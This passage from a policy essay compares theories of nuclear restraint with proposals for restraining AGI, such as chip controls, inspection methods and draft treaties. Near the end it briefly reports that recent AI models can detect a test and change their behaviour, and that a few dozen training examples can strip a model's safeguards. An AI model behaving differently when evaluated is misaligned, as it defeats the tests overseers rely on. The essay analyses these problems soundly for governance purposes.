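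Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that security concerns shape both the politics and the norms. His best evidence is Iran, where Ayatollah Khomeini considered nuclear weapons contrary to Islam and cut back the Shah's nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution. The war with Iraq then led the regime to resume it. Farago is less convincing on South Africa, where he suggests that keeping the bomb away from the African National Congress was itself a security concern. If "security" includes a government's fear of its successors, the security model seems able to explain almost any decision.

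Recent evidence also counts against the model's prediction of a chain reaction. Potter's team studied 13 countries and found little sign that one state's bomb would lead most of the others to build their own. The team expected few new weapons programmes in the following ten years, and no new nuclear-armed state has appeared since.

### Trade, leaders and dictators

*The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (Solingen 1994) links a government's nuclear choices to how its supporters make their living. Exporters, large banks and highly skilled workers tend to favour an open economy because they need foreign markets, loans and technology, which a suspicious nuclear programme puts at risk. They also have a domestic reason to dislike such a programme, which is usually a big state enterprise with an open-ended budget. On the other side are protected industries, state employees, some armies, and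 nationalist or radical religious movements, which lose less from isolation. Argentina and Brazil fit this argument well, because both cut their multibillion-dollar nuclear investments as they shrank the state in the 1980s and 1990s.

Solingen calls this "a pattern, not an infallible rule". South Korea, her classic example, is a difficult case. Park Chung-hee's government depended on exports both when it started its weapons programme and when it cancelled it, so trade better explains why he gave in to American threats than why he risked starting the programme. India is an even harder case, because it began opening its economy in 1991 and tested five bombs seven years later. Among the former Soviet republics, Potter finds that Solingen's theory works best for Ukraine and worst for Belarus, whose leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a physicist who thought nuclear weapons immoral and unnecessary.

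Personal convictions like his are central to *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans's study of leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India. Hymans thinks nobody can calculate the consequences of getting a bomb in advance, so the decision depends on how a leader sees the nation. The leaders who choose the bomb are "oppositional nationalists", who see their country as locked in conflict with an enemy and at least that enemy's equal. They want a bomb out of fear and are proud enough to think they can manage it. Because few leaders are like this, Hymans asks in the book's chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* why there are any nuclear states at all.

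Libya is harder to explain because there is little reason to think Gaddafi's view of his country had changed by 2003. His beliefs may explain why he wanted a bomb but not why he stopped.

*Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, puts more weight on institutions. Earlier studies had compared democracies with dictatorships and found almost no difference. Way and Weeks think those studies lumped together two kinds of dictatorship. In Argentina and Brazil the generals shared power and could remove a president. In a "personalist" dictatorship such as Gaddafi's, one man controls appointments and the security forces, and no party or army command can easily overrule him.

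A ruler like that has a particular reason to want a bomb. He fears foreign intervention, but an army strong enough to deter it might overthrow him. A bomb could also deter intervention, and the scientists who build it are less likely to stage a coup. He can also ignore the cost, as North Korea's rulers did when they kept funding their programme while people starved in the 1990s.

Way and Weeks found that personalist dictatorships were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4 percent of their years in power according to one list of programmes and 7 percent according to another, compared with 2.7 and 2.1 percent for other governments. Slow programmes add more years, so these figures partly measure incompetence, and Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance of starting a programme. In their basic model, personalist dictators were about two and a half times as likely as other governments to start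 one, though this estimate rests on only 15 to 17 starts.

Israel and India built the bomb as democracies, so a country can do it without a dictator whom nobody can stop. The theory linking such dictators to the bomb also leaves out that they are free to give up a program, as Libya's did.

Some states wanted a bomb but could not build one. In a later book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans finds that at least half of the weapons projects launched since 1970 failed outright. He blames rulers in developing countries who interfere with their scientists and destroy the scientists' professionalism. This explanation fits Libya closely but North Korea less well, since the Kims kept everything under their personal control and still got a bomb, though it took them decades.

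### The taboo on use

The nuclear taboo is the widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable in almost any circumstances. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk links the taboo closely to the norm against acquiring the bomb. Once the details of Hiroshima and Nagasaki became public, many leaders recoiled from nuclear war and looked for other ways to protect their countries.

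A government that cannot imagine using a weapon values it less, so it starts to doubt that the weapon justifies the expense and the quarrels with other countries. The South African memorandum of 1988 included roughly this argument, in the form of a question about whom the country could bomb. Regional bans such as the Treaty of Tlatelolco then let neighbours show each other that they have reached the same conclusion.

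The taboo against using nuclear weapons only partly reduces their value, because a bomb can deter an invader without being used. The taboo also conflicts with American security guarantees, because the United States reassures its allies by saying that it might use nuclear weapons first. Sagan pointed out that other governments learn from this that great powers make nuclear threats. A policy that keeps Germany or Japan from wanting a bomb may therefore make one more attractive to other states.

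The selection effect casts the same doubt on the norm as on the treaty, since governments with no use for a bomb will appear to obey the norm even if it has no effect on them. Hymans, whom Potter quotes, attributes the NPT's apparent success mainly to the fact "that few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". Most of the 13 country studies also found little evidence that norms explained much by themselves.

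Maria Rost Rublee makes the best case for the influence of the nonproliferation norm in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), her study of Japan and Egypt. She argues that the Nonproliferation Treaty changed how much leaders valued having a bomb. Her theory doesn't easily explain why India tested in 1998, when the norm should have been at its strongest. India tested then partly to act before diplomatic pressure increased.

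A researcher would need to find a government that wanted a bomb, faced no other obstacle, and still held back to show that the norm causes restraint. Ukraine comes close, but it was short of money and did not have the launch codes. The norm probably matters most when a government is undecided, since it gives opponents of the bomb another argument and makes foreign pressure easier to organise. Khomeini's example suggests that a war can outweigh the norm.

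### Nine states compared

The table describes each state as it was when it decided to stop or, for the four that went ahead, when it got its first device. Many entries are matters of judgement.

| State | Severe military threat | Protector | Economic dependence on the outside | Change of leadership or regime | Organised domestic opposition | Technical progress | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
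| Sweden, stopped 1966 | Yes | Informal at most | Some, for reactor fuel | No | Strong | No plutonium production | Exploration |
| South Africa, stopped 1989 | Fading | None | High, under sanctions | New president | None in public | Six devices | Acquisition |
| Argentina, stopped 1990 | Low | None | High | Generals to elected government | Little | Small enrichment plant | Exploration at most |
| Brazil, stopped 1990 | Low | None | High | Generals to elected government | Little | Enrichment plant, test shaft | Exploration, perhaps more |
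| Libya, stopped 2003 | Yes | None | High, under sanctions | No | None | Centrifuge parts | Pursuit |
| Israel, went ahead 1967 | Yes | Private American assurance | High | New prime minister in 1963 | Little | Plutonium | Pursuit |
| India, went ahead 1974 | Yes | None firm | Limited | No | Little | Plutonium | Pursuit, under a peaceful label |
| Pakistan, went ahead late 1980s | Yes | American ally, no promise against India | High | Coup in 1977 | None | Highly enriched uranium | Pursuit |
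| North Korea, went ahead 2006 | Yes | China, but doubtful | Little trade, but Chinese food and fuel | Son succeeded father in 1994 | None | Plutonium | Pursuit |

All five states that stopped depended on the outside world for something they badly wanted, though Sweden less than the others. Israel and Pakistan depended on it too, but the United States could have pressed both of them harder and chose not to, so dependence seems to matter only when someone exploits it.

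New leaders took office before three of the five reversals, but new leaders in Israel, Pakistan and North Korea continued the programmes they inherited. A change of government gives a country a chance to stop, but the new leaders have to want to. Organised opposition mattered only in Sweden, the only one of the nine countries that had a long public debate before the decision. In the others, most people did not know enough about the programme to oppose it.

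Whether a state faced a severe threat separates the two groups best. All four states that went ahead faced one, and three of the five that stopped did not. Comparing technical progress is partly circular, because a state cannot build a bomb without the material, although it seems to separate the groups even better. All four states that went ahead had the material, and of the five that stopped, only South Africa did.

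The threat column sorts seven of the nine states correctly, but at least one of the table's first six conditions could well do that by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each condition applied to each state, any one condition would have a 46 in 512 chance, or about 9 percent, of sorting at least seven states correctly. The chance that at least one of the six would do so is 1 − (1 − 0.09)^6, or about 43 percent.

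The nine cases are not independent either. Argentina and Brazil stopped together, Pakistan was reacting to India, and Libya bought its centrifuges from Pakistan's supplier. The choice of states also distorts the result. A protector looks almost irrelevant here because the table leaves out West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, where American protection or support gave Washington much of its influence. It also leaves out every country that never considered a bomb. The table cannot settle the argument between the theories, which Liberman could not settle even for South Africa alone. It can show that no single condition was both present in every reversal and absent from every state that went ahead.

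### What starts a reversal and what makes it last

The conditions that led these five states to abandon their weapons programs are long past. Sweden's Social Democrats no longer have to avoid a split over the bomb, and South Africa's isolation ended in the 1990s. All five states have since changed governments, yet none has restarted its program, so something other than the original reason must be keeping them from doing so.

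Lost skills slow any attempt to restart a weapons programme. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapon designers rely on practical judgement that they pass on in person, so the ability to build a bomb can decay when nobody practises it. A South African engineer who was 25 when the programme ended in 1989 is now 62. Lost skills do not prevent a restart, however, since the first designers had nobody to learn from and succeeded within a few years.

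Inspection helps by making a restart visible early, so a government can stay without weapons knowing it would probably get some warning if a neighbour changed course. New leaders also inherit inspections, whereas Khomeini's halt rested on his own convictions and did not survive the war with Iraq. Sagan adds that norms are "sticky" because over time they become rules inside a country's own institutions. The peaceful-use rule in Brazil's constitution is an example.

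Argentina, Brazil and South Africa might not have stopped so readily if they had also had to give up enrichment. Keeping it gave them some protection if stopping proved to be a mistake, but it also gives later politicians a starting point for a new weapons program. In Brazil and Sweden, talk of a bomb returned when people began to feel less safe, which suggests that restraint still depends on the level of threat, even after sixty years.

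NPT members also notice how states outside the treaty are treated. After the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rules in 2008, diplomats from several countries that had joined the treaty fairly recently told Potter privately that their governments would have hesitated to join if they had foreseen the exemption.

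## Which of the conditions behind nuclear restraint hold for AGI?

Several conditions helped keep nuclear weapons rare, and none of them was enough by itself. Restraint over AGI would need the same conditions or substitutes for them.

Scholars disagree about how far the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) concludes that the two technologies differ more than they resemble each other. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, calls AI policy based on the analogy conceptually flawed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often acknowledge the differences: AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead it, and governments do not agree on how dangerous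 it is.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, and it shows that governments once took very radical proposals seriously. Learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. These are good reasons to study the history, but restraint will not work for AGI unless the conditions behind it hold there too.

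### Chips in place of fissile material

Compute is AGI's counterpart to highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, because both need a scarce input and a large, visible facility. Chips are easier to control as measured by the number of manufacturers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59. Belfield projects that by 2030 a leading training run could take tens of millions of today's advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile for long.

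The essay in AI Frontiers responds that AI has no true equivalent of plutonium, because smugglers move chips, Chinese firms may learn to make them, and better methods can partly substitute for them. Smuggling does occur, but on a small scale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million in advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, far too few for the training run Belfield describes.

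Better methods are a more serious problem. Clever design can reduce the plutonium a bomb needs, but only to a few kilograms. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute that AGI would need. If that requirement fell by two-thirds every year, a job that once took a five-gigawatt site would, after five years, take one of about 20 megawatts, which is much easier to hide. Belfield accepts that large gains of this kind, or ways of spreading training across many small sites, would weaken the case for controlling chips.

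A government could also try to restrict AI methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default. But secrecy did not keep the bomb rare, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. The greater technical obstacle was the shortage of fissile material. The equivalent for AI is a shortage of compute, which better methods would ease.

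Finished models are harder still to contain. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that anyone with access to the file can copy it without the physical limits that apply to fissile material. Unlike someone who steals a bomb, someone who steals a model can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

Many developers also publish their models' weights. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, slightly more than in October 2025. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real lag may be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*,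 Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the coding and agent work that customers pay to have closed models do.

The first condition therefore holds for training an AGI but not for copying one. In 2026 a few governments could still slow or stop the training of a first AGI by controlling chips. If somebody trained one anyway and the weights got out, chip controls would limit how many copies people could run but would not make the model rare again.

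### Telling permitted AI from forbidden AI

The line between peaceful and military use of nuclear technology was never as clear as Klyman and Piliero thought. They wrote that reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose, whereas the same AI system could help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent. They were right about AI, but Japan reprocesses fuel for civilian use, Brazil wants submarine fuel enriched well beyond what most power reactors use, and India called its first bomb peaceful. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of AI* that most proliferation crises were arguments about where the line lay. States had to negotiate it, and they settled on rules they could accept, which were not always the safest.

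If that is right, governments could negotiate a threshold for AI too, and some already have. Gomes notes that the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Such a number is arbitrary, but the IAEA's significant quantity is also somewhat arbitrary.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) raise a more careful objection in *Dual Use Deception*, which compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They agree that civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but argue that inspection was still possible because nuclear technology is used in only a small part of a country's military and economy, so a foreigner who sees all its reactors learns little about the rest. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal reactor know-how, but mentioned no wider military danger.

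| | Used for a few purposes | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Modern satellites, cyber weapons, AI: the "dead zone" |

An agreement in the dead zone requires close inspection, which neither side can safely allow. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so each side would have had to inspect the other's spacecraft, and the Reagan administration thought these inspections would reveal too much. The two governments did agree on missiles in the same period. Vaynman and Volpe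 extended the argument to AGI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They reject an "IAEA for AI" because its inspectors would probably need to see algorithms and training data.

Part of this objection does not apply to a ban on AGI, which would cover civilian and military systems alike. Robichaud similarly wrote in Asterisk in 2023 that AI safety experts worry as much about powerful civilian systems as about military ones. Under such a ban, inspectors could check how much computing a site does and ignore what it is for. Belfield describes a test in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips and learns from the replies only whether they are in use.

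An auditor who sees that a chip is busy would still need to know whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A limit on compute can also miss small changes to a finished model. According to Gomes, the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Nuclear inspectors had better instruments, such as the neutron detectors they used to enforce a 1987 treaty, which could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that no comparable method exists for detecting a harmful outcome from AI in advance.

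Governments could therefore set a limit, but checking compliance would be harder than in the nuclear case. Large data centres hold military and commercial secrets unrelated to AGI, which a rival's inspectors might see. Vaynman and Volpe are more convincing about this problem than about the difficulty of telling uses apart.

### What a state would give up

Sweden lost no income by giving up its nuclear weapons program, and it kept its reactors. Most members of the NPT gave up something they could hardly have used. A state that renounced AGI, by contrast, would give up a system able to do most paid intellectual work.

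The best argument for a parallel with nuclear restraint is that a ban on AGI need not cover all AI. Governments could keep the systems they have and share the benefits, much as the NPT allows nuclear power. Belfield proposes an international AI agency with three main tasks, one of which is to promote research and share access and benefits. An AGI that nobody could control might also do more harm than good to the state that built it.

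The best reply, from the essay in AI Frontiers, is that even a crude bomb changes a country's position completely, so the decision to build one is close to yes or no. AI becomes more useful with each improvement, so wherever a government stops, the next step would have brought in more money. According to Cloutier and colleagues, coding and agent work helped take the annual revenue of Anthropic, a leading AI company, above $65 billion. This shows that a country could keep a lot of value without AGI, but also that many people would lose by stopping.

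Of all the conditions behind nuclear restraint, domestic opposition from business applies least to AGI. The exporters and banks that opposed nuclear programmes in Solingen's account would expect to profit from AGI. Fear of losing control of AGI could outweigh the expected profit, but only in a government that took the danger seriously.

### Protection for those who hold back

The AGI counterpart of a security guarantee would be a promise to protect a state from rivals with more advanced AI, and perhaps to let it use the protector's AI systems.

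In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike. The attacker could never test such a plan, and the defender could use decoys, random movements and systems cut off from any network. If he is right, a state without AGI would still be safe from invasion under a reliable nuclear umbrella. Belfield suggests that the United States could build advanced AI jointly with its allies, which would give them a reason not to build their own.

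But a nuclear umbrella does not protect against every threat from AGI. Fearon himself expects the main danger to come from small groups that use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons or to turn a society against itself, and a threat to retaliate against a state does little to stop them. The umbrella also cannot protect a country's industries from a competitor with AGI. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe. If they think a rival is about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they will not find Fearon's reasoning reassuring.

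Protection could still persuade middle powers such as Japan or Germany to forgo AGI, if they trusted their protector more than some American allies now trust the United States. It offers nothing to the United States or China, because neither has a stronger state to protect it.

### The interests of the strongest powers

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the NPT because both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Most of the resources for building AGI are also held by two countries. The United States has roughly three quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters and China has about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes. If those two agreed to keep AGI from everyone else, few states could defy them.

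The NPT let the superpowers keep their weapons. A ban on AGI would first bind those leading its development, so the closer precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international body would have owned the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected it. One work in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent, and that the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

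AGI could give rival countries a common interest in stopping development, which the bomb did not. Unlike a bomb, an AGI might not do what its owner wants, and its builder would then be in as much danger as anyone. If American and Chinese leaders both believed this, neither would be giving up an advantage by stopping. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, assumes such an interest and would have the two countries check on each other.

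The condition therefore holds for keeping AGI from third countries, though American limits on chip sales to China make even that cooperation between the two countries harder. Until both governments fear AGI more than they fear each other, a ban that also applied to them would probably fail, as the attempt to put nuclear technology under international control did in 1946.

### Companies as well as states

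Every state that built a bomb did so through its own government, whereas AI came out of the private sector. Klyman and Piliero counted 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments, and saw this as one of the main reasons that nuclear methods would not transfer to AI.

However, only a few companies can train the most advanced models. Belfield puts the number at five to ten, because the cost shuts out universities, start-ups and most countries. These companies have known addresses, and governments can license, fine or close them. Companies that need customers also have reason to announce what they have made, whereas Israel and Iraq had strong reason to keep their nuclear work secret. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect progress towards AGI to be fairly visible, though they warn that a state could hide military work behind commercial work.

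Private ownership makes a ban harder to adopt. AI companies and their investors can lobby against limits that would cost them a lot of money, whereas no industry expected to grow rich from a Swedish bomb. Once a ban is in place, detecting a violation by a large company might be easier than finding a secret weapons laboratory, but this advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and no inspectorate could track everyone who downloads and modifies them. For now, the condition that only a few actors can build the technology holds better than the critics admit, because training a leading model still takes so much compute.

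### Rules before a disaster

The atomic bombings of 1945 showed everyone what the rules were meant to prevent. Klyman and Piliero noted that AI had caused no comparable loss of life, and no AI accident since then has killed people on that scale. Leaders have less reason to act quickly when people cannot see the harm. More generally, *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) finds that states have often signed binding treaties on technologies that cause direct physical destruction, but have cooperated informally at best on information technologies such as computer networks.

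Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to credit the nuclear rules to the shock of Hiroshima. Several people involved in the early debates thought nobody could stop the bomb from spreading, and setting up the IAEA took more than a decade. Robichaud likewise finds that the rules took about three decades, and several later alarms, to become strong. Disaster was therefore not enough to produce good rules quickly. We cannot tell from nuclear history whether good rules can emerge without a disaster, because Hiroshima came before all the nuclear rules.

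Belfield hopes that safety tests will serve as a warning in place of a disaster, by showing governments what a model could do before anyone uses it that way. Tests can reveal some dangers, such as help with making weapons, but a test report will not frighten the public as photographs of a destroyed city did. There is also less time. Vaynman and Volpe assumed in 2025 that AGI could arrive within five to ten years, which would be too soon for three decades of gradual improvement. The critics therefore have the better argument on this condition.

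### One failure may be too many

People call nuclear nonproliferation a success even though nine states have nuclear weapons. The world could tolerate each new arsenal partly because other states already had their own and could deter the new nuclear state. A single failure might defeat a ban on AGI, if the first AGI escaped control or gave its owner a lasting lead over everyone else.

A limit of zero also makes cheating more tempting. A hundred hidden warheads would give a state a much greater advantage over a rival with none than over a rival with a thousand. Similarly, a secret AGI would be worth most if everyone else kept the ban.

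The nuclear record suggests that this standard is hard to meet. Suppose that ten states could build AGI and that each independently had a 1.14 percent chance per year of trying, the rate Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated for nuclear weapons among states in the NPT. The chance of at least one attempt in ten years would be 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^100, or about 68 percent.

| Capable states | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one attempt in ten years |
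|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.65% (estimate for states outside the NPT) | More than 99% |
| 10 | 1.14% (estimate for states inside it) | 68% |
| 2 | 1.14% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |

These figures illustrate the problem and are not a forecast. The 1.14 percent is an average over treaty members, most of which had neither the means nor a strong reason to build a bomb, while the ten states here are by definition able to build AGI. AGI would also be worth far more to an economy than nuclear weapons are. Companies in several countries are already trying to build it, so a ban would have to stop work in progress, which is harder than discouraging a government from starting. And the attempts would not be independent, because a state that suspected its rival of cheating would be more likely to cheat as well.

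Other differences mean the figures overstate the risk. An attempt can fail, as at least half of the nuclear weapons projects since 1970 did. If half of the attempts at AGI failed too, the 68 percent would become a 44 percent chance of at least one success. Inspectors or spies might also catch a violator in time, particularly if training still needed a huge data centre.

The argument also depends on what AGI turns out to be. The essay in AI Frontiers calls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, an ambiguous and unproven idea, and expects AI's value to grow gradually. If so, one violation would give the cheater only a temporary advantage, and a ban that delayed AGI or kept it to a few states could count as a success by the nuclear standard. But if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, even a ban as effective as the NPT would be far from good enough.

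Either way, reducing the number of states able to attempt AGI from ten to two lowers the chance of an attempt from 68 to 20 percent, even if no government's intentions change. Chip controls might achieve this, but the two remaining states would probably be the United States and China, which have the most to gain from going ahead.

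## What would an AGI treaty take from the nuclear one?

The closest nuclear precedent for an AGI treaty is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would eventually have disarmed the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants drafted the first version for the State Department in March 1946. They did not think inspection alone could stop a government that ran its own nuclear plants from building a bomb. An international authority would therefore own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" material, which the consultants believed nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International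 Control of Powerful Technology* that this belief was wrong.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and made the plan harsher by demanding swift punishment of violators and an end to the Security Council veto in nuclear matters. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs until a late stage. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first destroy all their bombs, within three months, and that each punish its own violators. That December ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

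Baruch's changes may not have mattered much. Summerscales writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the earlier version, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any version would have succeeded. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet plants to bomb.

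The order of the steps was also a problem. Because only one side had the bomb, almost any first step favoured one side over the other. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that two equally strong countries might have found a fair exchange more easily. AI looks more promising in this respect, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the United States.

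Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical plans can win official support after a shock, but that the support may be shallow. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and the Soviet government was doing much the same. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They expect no broad agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

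### Four designs

Several researchers have since drafted plans for AI. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from both the NPT and the 1993 ban on chemical weapons. Four later plans show how much the designs differ.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, backed by an international AI agency. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's regulation of leading AI developers.

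The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wants a halt that could last decades. Its draft treaty would start with the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the two countries would govern the treaty through a council that acts only by unanimous agreement.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), proposes a national strategy for the United States. As Hatz outlines it, the country would compete in AI while keeping dangerous systems from rogue actors. The great powers would deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack AI infrastructure.

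*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt all training that uses more than a set amount of computing.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | US–China draft treaty | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Compute Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Eventually, the largest training runs without a regulator's approval | Training above 10^24 calculations, and research leading towards superintelligence | The spread of dangerous AI to rogue actors | Training above a limit that experts would revise |
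| Who may continue | Approved companies, or a joint project of the United States and its allies | Nobody above the limit | The great powers, under threat of attack | Nobody above the limit during the pause |
| What others check | Large data centres and chip stocks | Chip factories, sites with more than 16 advanced chips, and researchers' work | The security of chips and model weights | Chips, from factory to user |
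| What members receive | Advanced chips and a share of AI's benefits | Use of existing AI, and assurance that rivals have stopped | It has no members | Assurance that others have paused |
| How it punishes violations | Loss of chip imports | Sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack | Attacks on AI infrastructure | Fines, seizure of chips, and chips that stop working |

The training limit in MIRI's draft is low. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, 20 times the limit. People could keep using models like it, because the draft bans new training but not the use of existing models.

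A limit on computing would not be enough, because training methods keep improving. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as it has in the past, then in three years 10^24 calculations will achieve as much as 2.7 × 10^25 do today, which is more than GPT-4 took. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. This restriction is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work out an idea without a large site or any special material.

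The draft's first article follows the NPT's, but many of the draft's procedures come from other treaties. Short-notice inspections come from the chemical weapons ban. The rules for gathering chips at known sites come from START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Both treaties are better models than the NPT for restraining the two leading powers, because they required the United States and Russia to give up existing weapons.

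### What inspectors could check

The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling chips. Inspectors could already visit data centres, examine cloud companies' billing records and look for heavy electricity use. But chips are not radioactive, so the detectors that find nuclear material at borders would miss them, and electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also monitors chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators trying to disguise their work.

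With more engineering, inspectors could also check chips' locations remotely. A trusted server would send a chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply would show that the chip was nearby. The survey cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. They include meters inside chips that count calculations, and records that prove how a developer trained a model. The survey estimates that these will take six to eight years or more to develop, so work begun in 2026 would produce them in about 2032 to 2034. By then, chipmaking may have spread too widely for anyone to require the meters. The survey estimates that this will happen in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. These dates are one researcher's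 reading of published estimates, but they suggest that any treaty signed soon would rely mostly on in-person inspections.

Developers could also avoid monitoring by splitting up their training runs. MIRI's draft requires monitoring only above 10^22 calculations. BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 calculations to train, which a developer could in theory divide into 58 runs of 10^22 each. Inspectors would have to find out that the runs belonged together.

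Nuclear inspection has no counterpart to judging what a model can do. A laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and the result does not depend on whether anybody is watching. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent AI models, by contrast, can detect a test and change their behaviour. Giving inspectors a model's weights and training records does not solve this, because nobody can reliably predict its behaviour from them.

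Al Ramiah and colleagues also argue that a test for dangerous abilities cannot find dangers its designers never thought of. They would base the limit on computing power and use broader tests to decide when to lower it. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, because a developer could secretly train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model below the limit.

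### How the designs would cope with nuclear failures

Belfield's plan could easily revive the resentment that the NPT caused. If an American-led project trained the most advanced models while other countries had to settle for less advanced ones, China could see it as another Baruch Plan. Belfield offers chips in return, much as the NPT offers help with nuclear energy. Chips may be the better reward, because they go out of date and members would have to stay in the agreement to get new ones. MIRI's draft applies the same training limit to everyone, but only the United States and China would sit on its council at first. *Superintelligence Strategy* offers other countries the least reason to cooperate.

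MIRI's draft also makes leaving harder than the NPT did for North Korea. It requires twelve months' notice instead of three, which gives the other members time to make sure the departing country can't build superintelligence. This might work against a small country, but the council needs unanimous agreement, so the United States or China could apparently block action against itself.

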